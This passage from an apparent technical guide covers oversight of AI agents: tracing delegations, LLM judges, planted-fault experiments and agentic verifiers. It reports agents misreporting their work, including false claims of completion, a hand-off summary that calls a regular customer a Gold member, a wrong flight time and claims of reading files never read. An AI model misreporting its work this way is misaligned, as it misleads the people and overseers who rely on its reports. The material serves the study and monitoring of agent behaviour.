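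Interception uses a program at a boundary outside the agents, such as a gateway between them and external services, to record whatever passes through. AgentSight, one of the systems in the review, uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs in the core of the operating system. It can observe an agent's exchanges with a model and effects on the system without changes to the agent's code. OpenTelemetry (2026) announced version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF tool on October 30.

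Suppose the command in span 7 also starts an old setup script that empties the shop's table of discount codes. The framework records the command and "48 passed". A monitor at the database records the deletion, but not that it came from a worker repairing the checkout. Someone has to connect the two records by time or by a shared identifier. Wang and colleagues found few systems that combine inside and outside records. Combining them is worth the trouble when a delegation can affect money or customer data, because otherwise the check depends on the framework having recorded everything important.

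### Shared names for spans and verdicts

OpenTelemetry's conventions use the name `invoke_agent` for a delegation, `chat` for a model call and `execute_tool` for a tool call. The conventions have changed quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.38 added an event for evaluation results, 1.39 added names for MCP, and 1.41 split `invoke_agent` into separate kinds of span for agents on a remote service and agents inside the same application. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved all its generative AI definitions to their own repository in June 2026 so that they could develop at their own pace.

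The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are not final. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository still labeled them "Development" and had no official release as of August 21. Summaries of Datadog's monthly news up to October don't mention a stable release either. Teams can use the conventions now but should record which version they use, because a later one may rename a field.

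Verdicts also have a standard place, the event `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which holds a score and an explanation. Boyu Wang notes that OpenTelemetry supplies only the format, so the judging has to happen elsewhere. Honeycomb recommends attaching the event to the span for the operation it assesses. A verdict on the shop's repair would therefore go on span 3, where a developer could look it up together with the brief and the cost. An example from OpenSearch, an open-source search and analytics project, attaches a "relevance" score of 0.95 to a trace ID. A trace ID is enough for a run with one result, but if the lead has delegated to three workers, the score also needs a span ID to show whose work it describes.

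A judge's own run can also have a trace. Hassieb (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Execution Tracing & Enhanced Observability*, announced that Langfuse, a tracing product, would create a trace for every judge run, containing the full prompt, the response and the token count, and link it to the score. Someone who doubts a verdict can then check whether the judge received the tool results.

A trace can follow the conventions and still be of little use for checking. On the span for a call to a remote agent, only the operation and the provider are always required. Token counts are recommended, and the messages sent to the model are opt-in. With these defaults, span 3 would show that a delegation took place and how many tokens it used, but not what the brief asked for.

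Software packages also vary in how well they apply the conventions. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) gives a Datadog engineer's personal ranking of them. Some replace the standard names with their own. Spring AI uses the right names but sends everything as text, so a token count arrives as the string "42" instead of a number. OpenLIT puts tool calls in the attributes of the parent span instead of giving them their own spans. When a name doesn't match, the dashboard shows a zero and no error message, so a worker can appear to have used no tokens and cost very little. Groves advises developers to inspect the raw spans before trusting a claim of compatibility.

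Fields with the correct names can still differ in meaning between systems. Wang and colleagues conclude that putting records from different systems into the same structure doesn't make them equivalent. For example, one provider's count of input tokens may include cached text, while another's may leave it out. A lead that compares two workers on cost could therefore choose the wrong one. Greptime's list for version 1.40 includes a guide to calculating input tokens for Anthropic's models.

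### Private data and missing spans

Full tool results are valuable evidence but risky to keep. If the shop's worker looks up redeemed codes, customers' names and email addresses may end up in the trace, and a settings file could add a password. AAIF recommends removing sensitive data before it leaves systems that the company controls. It also recommends storing only metadata by default and keeping full content for a sample of runs, for failures and for debugging. Boyu Wang advises teams to decide, before they switch on full recording, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may read it.

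These rules are sensible for monitoring, but they can remove the evidence a check needs. Sentry's assistant returned its answer without an error, so a system that kept full content only for failed runs would have discarded the data that exposed the fabrication. The shop could keep full results until the lead has accepted the work and any planned review is over, then delete the text but keep the IDs, versions and verdicts. If the manager complains a week later, the full text may already be gone, so the retention period should depend on how late complaints usually arrive.

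If a program redacts a trace by replacing every email address with the same word, nobody can tell whether a worker wrote to the right customer. Replacing each address with its own placeholder throughout the trace preserves that information without showing the address. The company still has to protect any list that connects the placeholders to real people.

Spans can also go missing by accident. OpenTelemetry warns that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Similarly, if a trace has no span for the tests, the worker may have skipped them or a program may have lost the record. Some systems also keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample works for measuring average speed, but it leaves some delegations with no record.

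A program can find some gaps by comparing records. If the worker's messages contain a request to run the tests, the trace should contain a tool span with the same call ID. If that span is missing, the record is incomplete, and the missing test result doesn't count against the worker. The verdict on that criterion should be "Unknown", and the lead can run the tests again before accepting the repair.

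## What does a judge miss when it reads only the final reply?

Full traces are long, expensive to process and sometimes full of private data, which are reasons to give a judge only the request and the final reply. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured what a judge misses when it sees only those two things. Mohammadi planted known faults in correct runs to tell whether a judge had noticed a fault or would have flagged the run anyway.

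### A refund desk with planted faults

A simulated support desk handles refund requests for an online retailer. A written procedure tells the agent to identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm that the customer is eligible and refund exactly the authorized amount. If the customer isn't eligible, the agent must escalate the case. Either way, it then sends a reply that claims only what the tool results support. The requests cover six situations: full refunds, refunds with a restocking fee, expired refund windows, non-refundable items, orders that belong to someone else and orders already refunded.

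Like a real payment service, the refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, so an agent can skip the check and still send the right amount.

In the main experiment, a fixed six-step script played the agent and followed the procedure every time. A second program created each faulty run by copying a correct run, its "clean parent", making one change and replaying the altered steps, so every tool result still came from the simulation.

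| Fault | The change | Right refund or escalation? | Reply changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
| Invented argument | Asks for the policy on a product code that doesn't exist | Yes | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without confirming eligibility | In half the runs | No |
| Ignored result | Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | No | No |
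| Early stop | Sends a holding message without refunding or escalating | No | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds an unsupported claim to the reply | Yes | Yes |

The 400 runs consisted of 50 for each fault and 100 clean runs. In 175 of the faulty runs, the fault was silent, meaning the case still ended in the correct refund or escalation. In the other 125, the fault made the outcome wrong.

### Why recall can mislead

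The reply-only judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model that Mohammadi ran on a single workstation. It received the desk's procedure, the customer's request and the final reply. Its prompt included an instruction not to report a fault just because it couldn't see the steps.

For four of the six faults, the reply is identical to the one in the clean parent run, so the judge gets the same prompt for both runs. Its verdicts must therefore match, apart from random variation, and they did in all 151 pairs for which Mohammadi had both verdicts.

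Yet the judge's recall on these four faults ranged from 34% to 76%, because it flags some kinds of reply whether or not anything is wrong. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 runs about orders already refunded, but none of the other 50. Recall for each fault therefore depended on where the program could plant it. Wrong tools and invented arguments can occur in any run, and recall was 34% for both. An ignored restocking fee can occur only where there is a fee, and the judge flagged most of those replies anyway, so recall was 76%. A developer who saw only the 76% might conclude that the judge was good at catching wrong refund amounts.

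In October, Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and flags on the same 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23. The judge's ability to detect these faults hadn't changed, since it couldn't detect them in either month.

### Paired discrimination

Paired discrimination leaves out the flags that a judge would have raised anyway. It is the judge's flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on their clean parents:

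$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $b_{10}$ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and $b_{01}$ is the number in which it flags only the clean parent. A judge gets 1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean parent, and 0 if it flags everything or nothing.

Mohammadi had verdicts on both runs for 251 of the 300 faults. The reply-only judge flagged only the faulty run in 43 pairs and only the parent run in 2, so its paired discrimination was (43 − 2) / 251, or +0.163. The step-checking judge used the same model but received the full trace and an instruction to check each step against the procedure. It flagged only the faulty run in 208 pairs and never flagged only the parent run, so its paired discrimination was 208 / 251, or +0.829.

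| Judge | Recall | False alarms in 100 clean runs | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-only, 14B model | 0.613 | 33 | +0.163 |
| Step-checking, 14B model | 0.857 | 0 | +0.829 |
| Majority of three step-checking votes, 14B model | 0.843 | 1 | +0.813 |
| Step-checking, 8B model | 0.990 | 100 | −0.012 |
| Program with eight fixed rules | 0.667 | 0 | +0.602 |

Subtracting the reply-only judge's false-alarm rate from its recall would give 0.283, which overstates how well the judge detects faults. The judge flags an unusually large share of refunds with a restocking fee, and these make up 37% of the faulty runs but only 17% of the clean ones. Comparing each faulty run with its own parent avoids this problem.

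Pairing also makes the reply-only judge look like a weaker safeguard against serious faults. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that broke the outcome and 45% of the silent ones, but after pairing, those figures fall to +0.393 and +0.048. The remaining effect comes entirely from early stops and invented promises, the two faults that change the reply.

The step-checking judge flagged every fault that left the reply unchanged. It raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, which could still mean many false alarms where faults are rare. Excluding early stops, where the fault is a missing action, the judge named the right step for all 209 faults it detected. But it misidentified the kind of fault in 74 of its 257 detections. For example, it called 35 of the 50 invented arguments a wrong tool. A lead that sends work back would therefore do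 better to pass on the faulty step than the judge's label for the fault.

The eight-rule program costs almost nothing to run and does much better than the reply-only judge, but it misses every wrong tool and every invented promise. Mohammadi later added a rule that requires the script's exact order of steps. It caught all 50 wrong tools but also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the other rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once.

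### What the judge sees and what it is told to do

The reply-only and step-checking judges read different material and had different instructions, so the first comparison can't show which caused their results to differ. In October, after publishing predictions, Mohammadi tested all four combinations of material and instructions with the same model. This time every fault had a judged parent.

| Material | Instruction | False alarms | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
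|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Full trace | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Full trace | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

When a fault leaves the reply unchanged, telling the judge to check each step doesn't help unless it can see the steps. Giving it the trace helps a great deal, even if it is told to judge only the reply. Under those conditions, the judge flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. The last two faults occur in steps that only gather information, and the judge mostly let them pass unless its prompt told it to check the steps. A lead that attaches a worker's trace but asks only whether the report is good would miss some faults in the same way.

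### The promises that the step judge accepted

No combination did well on invented promises. The program that planted them used four claims: a replacement was on its way, the agent had canceled a linked subscription, the customer had received a €10 voucher, and a courier would collect the item the next day. The step-checking judge flagged the voucher claim all 8 times but the other three only once in 42 runs.

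In one of the runs the judge missed, the reply mentioned a canceled subscription. No tool result referred to a subscription, and the desk has no tool for canceling one. The judge checked the six steps, found each one correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It mentioned the reply in its written reasons for 39 of its 41 misses, and in 11 it named the invented claim and accepted it.

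This result comes from only four sentences and one small model, so the exact rate means little. But it shows that a judge given the whole trace may still not compare the reply with that trace. One remedy is a separate check that looks for a tool result supporting each claim in the reply. Mohammadi didn't test one, but Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks individual claims in work reports, and it had good results.

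### A smaller model and a panel of three

Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, received the same trace and instruction as the step-checking judge and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99%, and its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.852. These scores are misleading by themselves, because three quarters of the runs were faulty and flagging every run would have scored about the same. The model gave only 15 different written reasons across its 400 verdicts. The experiment tested only one prompt and one model of this size, so it can't show whether the model was too weak or the prompt didn't suit it.

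Mohammadi also had the 14B model judge each run three times, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. This roughly tripled the time per run, from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds, and brought no measurable gain. A majority vote can correct mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but most of the judge's mistakes here didn't vary. For 32 of the 42 invented promises the panel missed, none of the three votes had flagged the run. A panel of different models might do better, since they might make different mistakes, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

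### Real agents and a second setting

The step-checking judge did less well when a language model played the agent. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests. The rule program and a check of the outcome labeled 13 of the runs faulty, all because the agent stopped early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, while the reply-only judge flagged 11. Of the 47 runs that passed the checks, the step-checking judge flagged 4 and the reply-only judge flagged 18.

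All seven runs that the step judge missed ended soon after the agent looked up the order, with a reply that sounded like a resolution. The planted early stops all used the same holding message, which is much easier to recognize as unfinished work. Thirteen runs are too few to rank the two judges, and the labels can't show whether an agent used the wrong tool or invented a promise, so some of the 47 passing runs may also be faulty. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a judge to catch other faults as well as it catches planted ones.

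When the program planted a fault by changing the amount of a refund, it kept the original reply, which still stated the authorized amount. The real agent stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. So some faults that a reply-only judge couldn't detect in the experiment might leave a clue in a real reply.

The zero for unchanged replies follows from the design and applies to any judge that sees only the request and the reply. The other numbers come from one simulated desk and two small models. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used the same method in a very different setting, with 416 faulty runs and six open models of up to 120 billion parameters. The agents looked up lab results and placed orders in simulated health records, and the planted errors included wrong patients, wrong doses and skipped lab checks. In each row below,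 the judges had to examine every step.

| What the judges saw | False alarms | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Plus tool calls | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Plus tool results | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Here, judges that saw only the answer did no better when the fault changed the answer than when it didn't. That is plausible in medicine, because a wrong laboratory value can read just as well as the right one. Judges that saw tool calls without their results still raised many false alarms. Showing judges the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at detecting misreported clinical values.

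### Right outcomes reached the wrong way

Planted faults can't show how often real agents reach the right outcome by breaking the rules. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such cases in τ-bench, which tests agents on serving simulated airline and retail customers. Success depends largely on the final state of the database. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task four times.

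GPT-5 then judged the full transcript, using the company's policy and the reference information for the task. It checked six mandatory criteria: whether the agent had followed the policy, described the policy correctly, done what it claimed, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

| Agent | Retail successes | Retail, all criteria met | Airline successes | Airline, all criteria met |
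|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes contained at least one violation, depending on the agent and the domain. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the benchmark's score but fell behind once violations counted.

One of the violations occurred when the agent, GPT-5, handed a case to a human colleague. The caller had falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but its summary for the colleague called her a Gold member. The run got full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. The colleague could easily have granted compensation the caller wasn't entitled to. In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking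 booked the correct flight but told the passenger it left at 5 p.m., when the tool result showed 11 p.m.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline runs that the judge had flagged and confirmed violations in 124. They checked only violations the judge had reported, so their results give little evidence of how many it missed. The criteria also treat every violation alike, whether the agent misquoted a baggage rule or canceled a booking that the policy said it couldn't cancel. *Willful Disobedience* reports that *AgentPex*, the trace-checking tool, found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. But these violations include sending text to the user in the same message as a tool call, which may make no difference to the customer. These results show that a correct database is weak evidence of correct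 procedure, but they don't measure how much harm the violations would do.

### False claims of completion

An agent can also fail at the task and report that it is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and examines it in 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models. A program searched the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs for claims such as "has been processed" and admissions such as "I cannot". It classed 616 of the failures (36%) as false successes, 753 as honest failures and the rest as ambiguous. A human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

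False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The customer's ability to check may have discouraged false claims, although Advani warns that one domain isn't enough to establish the cause.

A judge that reads only the reply is poorly equipped to catch a false success because the reply itself is false. However, judges with the full transcript also did poorly. Advani tested five models with five prompts each and measured the AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, after Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message left in, the same model scored 0.58. Giving it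 the official task specification, including the expected actions, raised this only to 0.63.

The judges also tended to rate honest reports of failure as more suspicious than false claims of success, although the task had failed in both cases. This would make sense if they took confident closing language as evidence that the work was done.

These results are much worse than those of Mohammadi's step-checking judge. One likely reason is that every planted fault at the refund desk was a single departure from a short written procedure. Most of Advani's prompts asked whether the agent had completed the task, although a checklist didn't help much. The judge models also differed, and nobody has run these set-ups on the same traces.

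Simple text classifiers, which learn the words and phrases that distinguish false successes from real ones, did better. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in their training data. Advani's claim that they also find four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flag the same share of runs doesn't hold up, because the two were measured on very different mixes of runs. At a flag rate of 10%, the published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs but about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only about 22% of them. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are. It still favors the classifiers, but theirs fell to 0.69 or lower when they were trained on airline runs and tested on retail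 ones, or the reverse.

Advani reports an even wider gap on AppWorld, a test of agents that use everyday apps, with 0.95 for the classifier and 0.54 for the best judge. Every run in that comparison had failed. The classifier had to separate agents that reported success from agents that admitted failure, while the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task. A judge that correctly answered "no" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5, so the 0.54 is not evidence that the judges were poor.

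Even newer models can make false claims that hide gaps in their work. In the file reviews run by Smyth and colleagues, agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had at least touched every file. When agents had to delegate parts of the review, they covered more files, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

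## When does a judge need to gather its own evidence?

Even a judge that reads every step can't settle a criterion if the answer isn't in the trace. You et al. describe two such gaps. In the first, nobody recorded the relevant state of the world. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) mentions edits that an agent never saved and operations that fail without a visible warning. The trace then shows what the agent attempted but not the effect. In the second, the judge lacks a fact. If a worker's report states a drug dose, for example, the trace shows which page the dose came from, but the guidance may have changed since that page was written. The judge's own knowledge may be just as old, and a judge that relies on it can reject correct work because it is unfamiliar.

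An agentic judge runs checks or gathers evidence before giving its verdict. Whether a lead needs one depends on the criterion. A plain judge, which works only from its prompt, can decide whether the shop's support note promises a refund. Finding out whether the phone app still accepts expired codes requires reading the app's source code or trying an expired code, which an agentic judge can do.

### Five checks on a login page

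Suppose the lead asks a worker to build a small web application where staff can look up discount codes. The brief says staff must be able to log in with an account they created earlier, and the application must refuse wrong passwords. The worker reports that login works, and its trace contains a passing login test.

You and colleagues write the work of an agentic judge as a loop. The state $s_t$ is everything the judge has to go on after $t$ checks, so $s_0$ holds the brief, the report and the trace. A policy $\pi$ uses the state to choose the next check, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$. Running that check returns an observation, $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$, and a function $u$ adds the result to the state:

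$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The judge then chooses another check or stops. If it stops after $T$ checks, a function $g$ turns the final state into the verdict, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$.

| $t$ | Check $a_t$ | Observation $o_t$ | What the judge adds to its state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Create a test account and log in | "Welcome" | The right password works |
| 1 | Log in again with a wrong password | "Welcome" | Either any password works, or the browser is still logged in |
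| 2 | Repeat the wrong password in a fresh browser | "Wrong password" | The application refuses wrong passwords |
| 3 | Restart the server and log in with the test account | "No such user" | The account may be gone |
| 4 | Read the code that stores accounts | It keeps them in memory and never writes them to disk | Every restart deletes all accounts |

The judge stops at $T = 5$ and fails the work because staff can't log in with accounts they created earlier. It could have stopped after the second check and wrongly reported that the application accepts any password, when its own first login had caused that result. A judge that only read the code might also have found the real fault, but the fault couldn't show up in the worker's test run because the worker never restarted the server.

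You et al. also count less flexible judges, which follow a fixed list of checks or plan all their checks in advance, provided the results feed into the verdict. They don't count a system that only averages several overall scores from a model, even if each prompt gives the model a different persona.

### Tools, plans, memory and several judges

Tools give the judge access to evidence outside its prompt. In a sample of 34 tool-using judges, You and colleagues found that running code and searching were the most common uses. Some tools search only a stored trace. MLflow's *Agent-based Scorer (aka. Agent-as-a-Judge)* describes such a judge in MLflow, a platform for developing AI applications. The judge's four tools fetch a summary of the trace, list its spans, open one span in full and search all spans for a pattern. In MLflow's example, the judge looks for slow operations and returns "needs_improvement"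 after finding a data request that took 2.5 seconds against a 2-second limit, along with three calls that look like duplicates. In the trace of the shop's repair, a judge could find "48 passed" by searching for "passed", without reading the rest.

This solves the problem of traces that may be too long to fit into a prompt. It closes neither of the two gaps, because the judge still has access only to what the system recorded. MLflow recommends it for exploring a new application or an unexplained failure, and plain judges for routine monitoring because they are faster and cheaper.

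A judge can plan what to check and where to look. CodeVisionary, which assesses generated code, plans for each requirement whether to run the program, analyze the code without running it, inspect the user interface or search the web. A judge can also keep a memory of what it finds. TALE, which checks answers against web sources, records its queries, the evidence they returned and its reflections on that evidence, so that each new search can build on the earlier ones.

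Several judges can also divide the work or challenge one another. In CollabEval, judges assess the work separately, then discuss each other's reasons until they agree or stop changing their positions, and a final judge gives the verdict. You et al. caution that such agreement can suppress a minority with better evidence. For the login page, it would probably be more useful to have one judge operate the application while another reads its code.

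### The DevAI study

*Agent-as-a-Judge*, the study that introduced the name in October 2024, compared agentic and plain judges on a new benchmark, DevAI. The benchmark has 55 tasks in building small AI programs, with 365 requirements in total. Three coding agents (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands) attempted every task with GPT-4o as their model. Three experts spent about 58 hours judging which requirements each agent had met, then 28.5 hours debating to reach a consensus. The table gives the share of requirements on which each judge agreed with that consensus.

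| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not met" every time | 78% | 55% | 57% |
| Plain judge, no trace | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Plain judge, with trace | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Agentic judge, no trace | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Agentic judge, with trace | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| One expert, on average | 89% | 85% | 86% |

The first row is calculated from the experts' count of requirements met and does not appear in the study. It shows that the plain judge achieved little without a trace, particularly on OpenHands, where it beat a fixed answer by about three percentage points. The agentic judge did about as well as a single expert, even without a trace.

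Most of the improvement came from finding and reading the right files. On OpenHands, a version of the judge that could only answer questions about the requirements agreed with the experts 65% of the time. Adding a map of the project raised this to 76%, reading files to 82%, and locating the files relevant to each requirement to 90%. The researchers also built planning and memory modules but left them out of the best version. Planning was unstable, and memory made the judge worse because one wrong verdict led to others.

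This version of the judge was chosen as the best using results on DevAI itself, so the agreement might be lower on new tasks. The judge also inspected files without running the programs. If the code was hard to follow, inspection wouldn't be enough to check a requirement such as "wrong passwords are refused".

### Why fixed pairs of answers are a weak test

Later comparisons were less favorable. You et al. compiled scores on three benchmarks for five agentic judges and three plain judges trained to reason before they choose. On each benchmark, the judge chooses the better of two finished answers, so guessing would score about 50.

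| Judge | Agentic? | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Yes | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Yes | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Yes | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RM-R1 | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| RRM | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |

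TIR-Judge, an agentic judge that can run code as it reasons, has the best score on RewardBench and RM-Bench, but two plain judges slightly beat it on JudgeBench. The other four agentic judges score below all three plain judges on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The ability to run code didn't guarantee an advantage even in mathematics. TIR-Judge leads the plain judges on RM-Bench's mathematics questions with 91.9, but on JudgeBench's mathematics questions it scores 71.8, below the plain judge RRM at 83.2.

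The table can't isolate the effect of gathering evidence, because the judges use different underlying models, most of them small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. You et al. also took the scores for TIR-Judge and the three plain judges from published comparisons, but ran missing tests for other judges themselves. Those four judges have the highest scores on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so differences in test setup may explain part of the gap.

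Fixed pairs of answers are a poor test of evidence gathering because they give the judge little to inspect. The judge can redo a calculation or run code from either answer, but it has no application to open or database to query. The score also depends only on the final choice, so the judge gets no credit for choosing a revealing check, stopping at the right time or admitting that the evidence is insufficient. In such a test, the login page would be one of two pieces of code, and the judge could choose the better one even if both lost every account on restart.

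### Tests with something to inspect

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested evidence gathering more directly. It used 516 agent runs on 155 tasks in web search, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, a program replayed the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge could then explore with tools. The same model judged the runs with and without tools, so differences between models don't affect the comparison.

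Tools raised the F1 score of GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains varied widely by task type. GPT-5-mini's score rose by 31 points on presentations but by less than 2 on databases, where it reached 67.3. The database score is weak, since a judge that accepted every run would score 66.7 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures.

A stronger model can also make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without any, ahead of GPT-5-mini with them. When Shi and colleagues allowed DeepSeek-V3.2 more rounds of interaction, its scores rose, especially when the starting limit was low. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini improved from low to medium effort but lost some of that gain at high effort.

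Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA, a judge that inspects a phone or computer after an agent has finished. It first finds out where the application keeps its data, then writes a rubric and checks each item. The judge can use the agent's statement that it has finished to decide where to look, but never as proof that a requirement was met. It can confirm a requirement from one reading of lasting evidence, such as a saved file, but needs two separate checks that agree to reject one. If the evidence is inconclusive, the judge abstains.

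The comparison included a model-written script that checked the final state and a plain judge that saw the agent's screens. All three used Gemini 3 Flash, and the benchmarks' own checking programs supplied the right answers. An abstention counts as not accepting the run.

| Tasks | Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone apps | Plain | 15.4% | 30.3% |
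| | Generated script | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| Desktop computer | Plain | 27.9% | 25.0% |
| | Generated script | 25.9% | 21.9% |
| | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% |
| Scientific software | Plain | 24.8% | 40.0% |
| | Generated script | 21.7% | 27.5% |
| | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 40.0% |

VeriCUA accepted the fewest failed runs in all three settings and rejected about 80% of false reports of completion. The scripts fell furthest behind VeriCUA in the scientific software, where some looked for data in the wrong place because the model had written them without inspecting the application. But VeriCUA's caution also led it to abstain on 18% to 30% of runs, and in the scientific software it failed to accept two in five runs that had succeeded. A lead could send the undecided runs to a person, but would have to allow for the extra work.

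*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the login example. It compares a judge that operates a web application with a mouse and keyboard to an agentic judge that can inspect only the code. The test used 222 versions of browser games and 412 requirements drawn from users' complaints and later feedback. Of these requirements, 323 were not met and 89 were met.

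With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, the judge that played the games identified 71.1% of the broken requirements, compared with 63.0% for the code-only judge. Playing the games helped, but the judge still missed more than a quarter of the faults that users had noticed. The two judges did about equally well on working requirements, identifying 92.1% and 91.0%. The paper's headline figures, 81.6% and 77.0%, are the averages of each judge's two rates. Each judge's accuracy across all 412 requirements was lower, at about 76% and 69%, because most of the requirements were broken.

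The benefit was larger when the verdicts guided repairs. An agent that checked its own work by playing the game fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts, compared with 55.4% for an agent that checked only the code. A stronger model also judged the repairs by playing the game, which could favor the first agent, but the first agent still did better when that model looked only at the code.

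On a different task, predicting which of two websites a user would prefer, interaction raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 65.6% to 69.1% but did not measurably improve GPT-5.6 Luna's.

### Cost, side effects and mistakes in the checks

An agentic judge doesn't have to cost much more than a plain one. In the DevAI study, the agentic judge cost $30.58 and the plain judge $29.63. The difference was small because the agentic judge selected which files to put in its prompt. However, it took 118 minutes instead of 11, which matters if a lead is waiting. Operating an application adds model calls, since the judge may need a new one after every click. Chi and colleagues call cost one of the biggest bottlenecks, and prices mostly limited them to GPT-5.6 Luna for operating the applications. They also tried planning all the actions in a single call, which is cheaper, but the judge then can't react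 if a page does something unexpected.

A lead needs fewer live checks if it runs code checks and a plain judge first, then opens the application only for criteria that are still unsettled. But a plain judge may give a confident verdict on something it can't see, so a mandatory criterion that depends on how the application behaves should get a live check even if the plain judge has passed it.

Checks can also change what they examine. The login judge created an account and restarted the server. A restart on the shop's live system could interrupt everyone logged in, and a judge that tested the checkout might place a real order. VeriCUA avoids this by using a fixed list of read-only commands. It rejects arguments that could run other commands, and compares the stored data it inspects before and after the check. On Android, it works from a saved snapshot of the phone, so another judge can later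 examine the same state.

A judge has to log in to test a login, which read-only access doesn't allow. It can do this safely on a copy of the application with invented accounts, although the copy's settings may differ from the live version's. The judge's permissions on the copy also need to be limited, because a web page or file can contain text that a model mistakes for instructions. You et al. list this risk among the dangers of giving judges tools.

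The judge can also make mistakes while checking. It may test the wrong thing, misread a result or, as at the second login check, disturb the application and blame the worker. Chi and colleagues cite WebDevJudge, a 2025 benchmark in which a judge that operated websites did worse than the best judges that didn't, because it made errors in planning and carrying out its actions. Requiring two separate refutations, as VeriCUA does, is one protection, though Sun and colleagues note that a stricter threshold makes the verdicts more precise but leaves more runs undecided. The lead should also keep the judge's trace. If the judge reports that login failed, the trace can show whether the application rejected the password or the judge typed it into the wrong box.

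## Can a trace show which agent and which step caused a failure?

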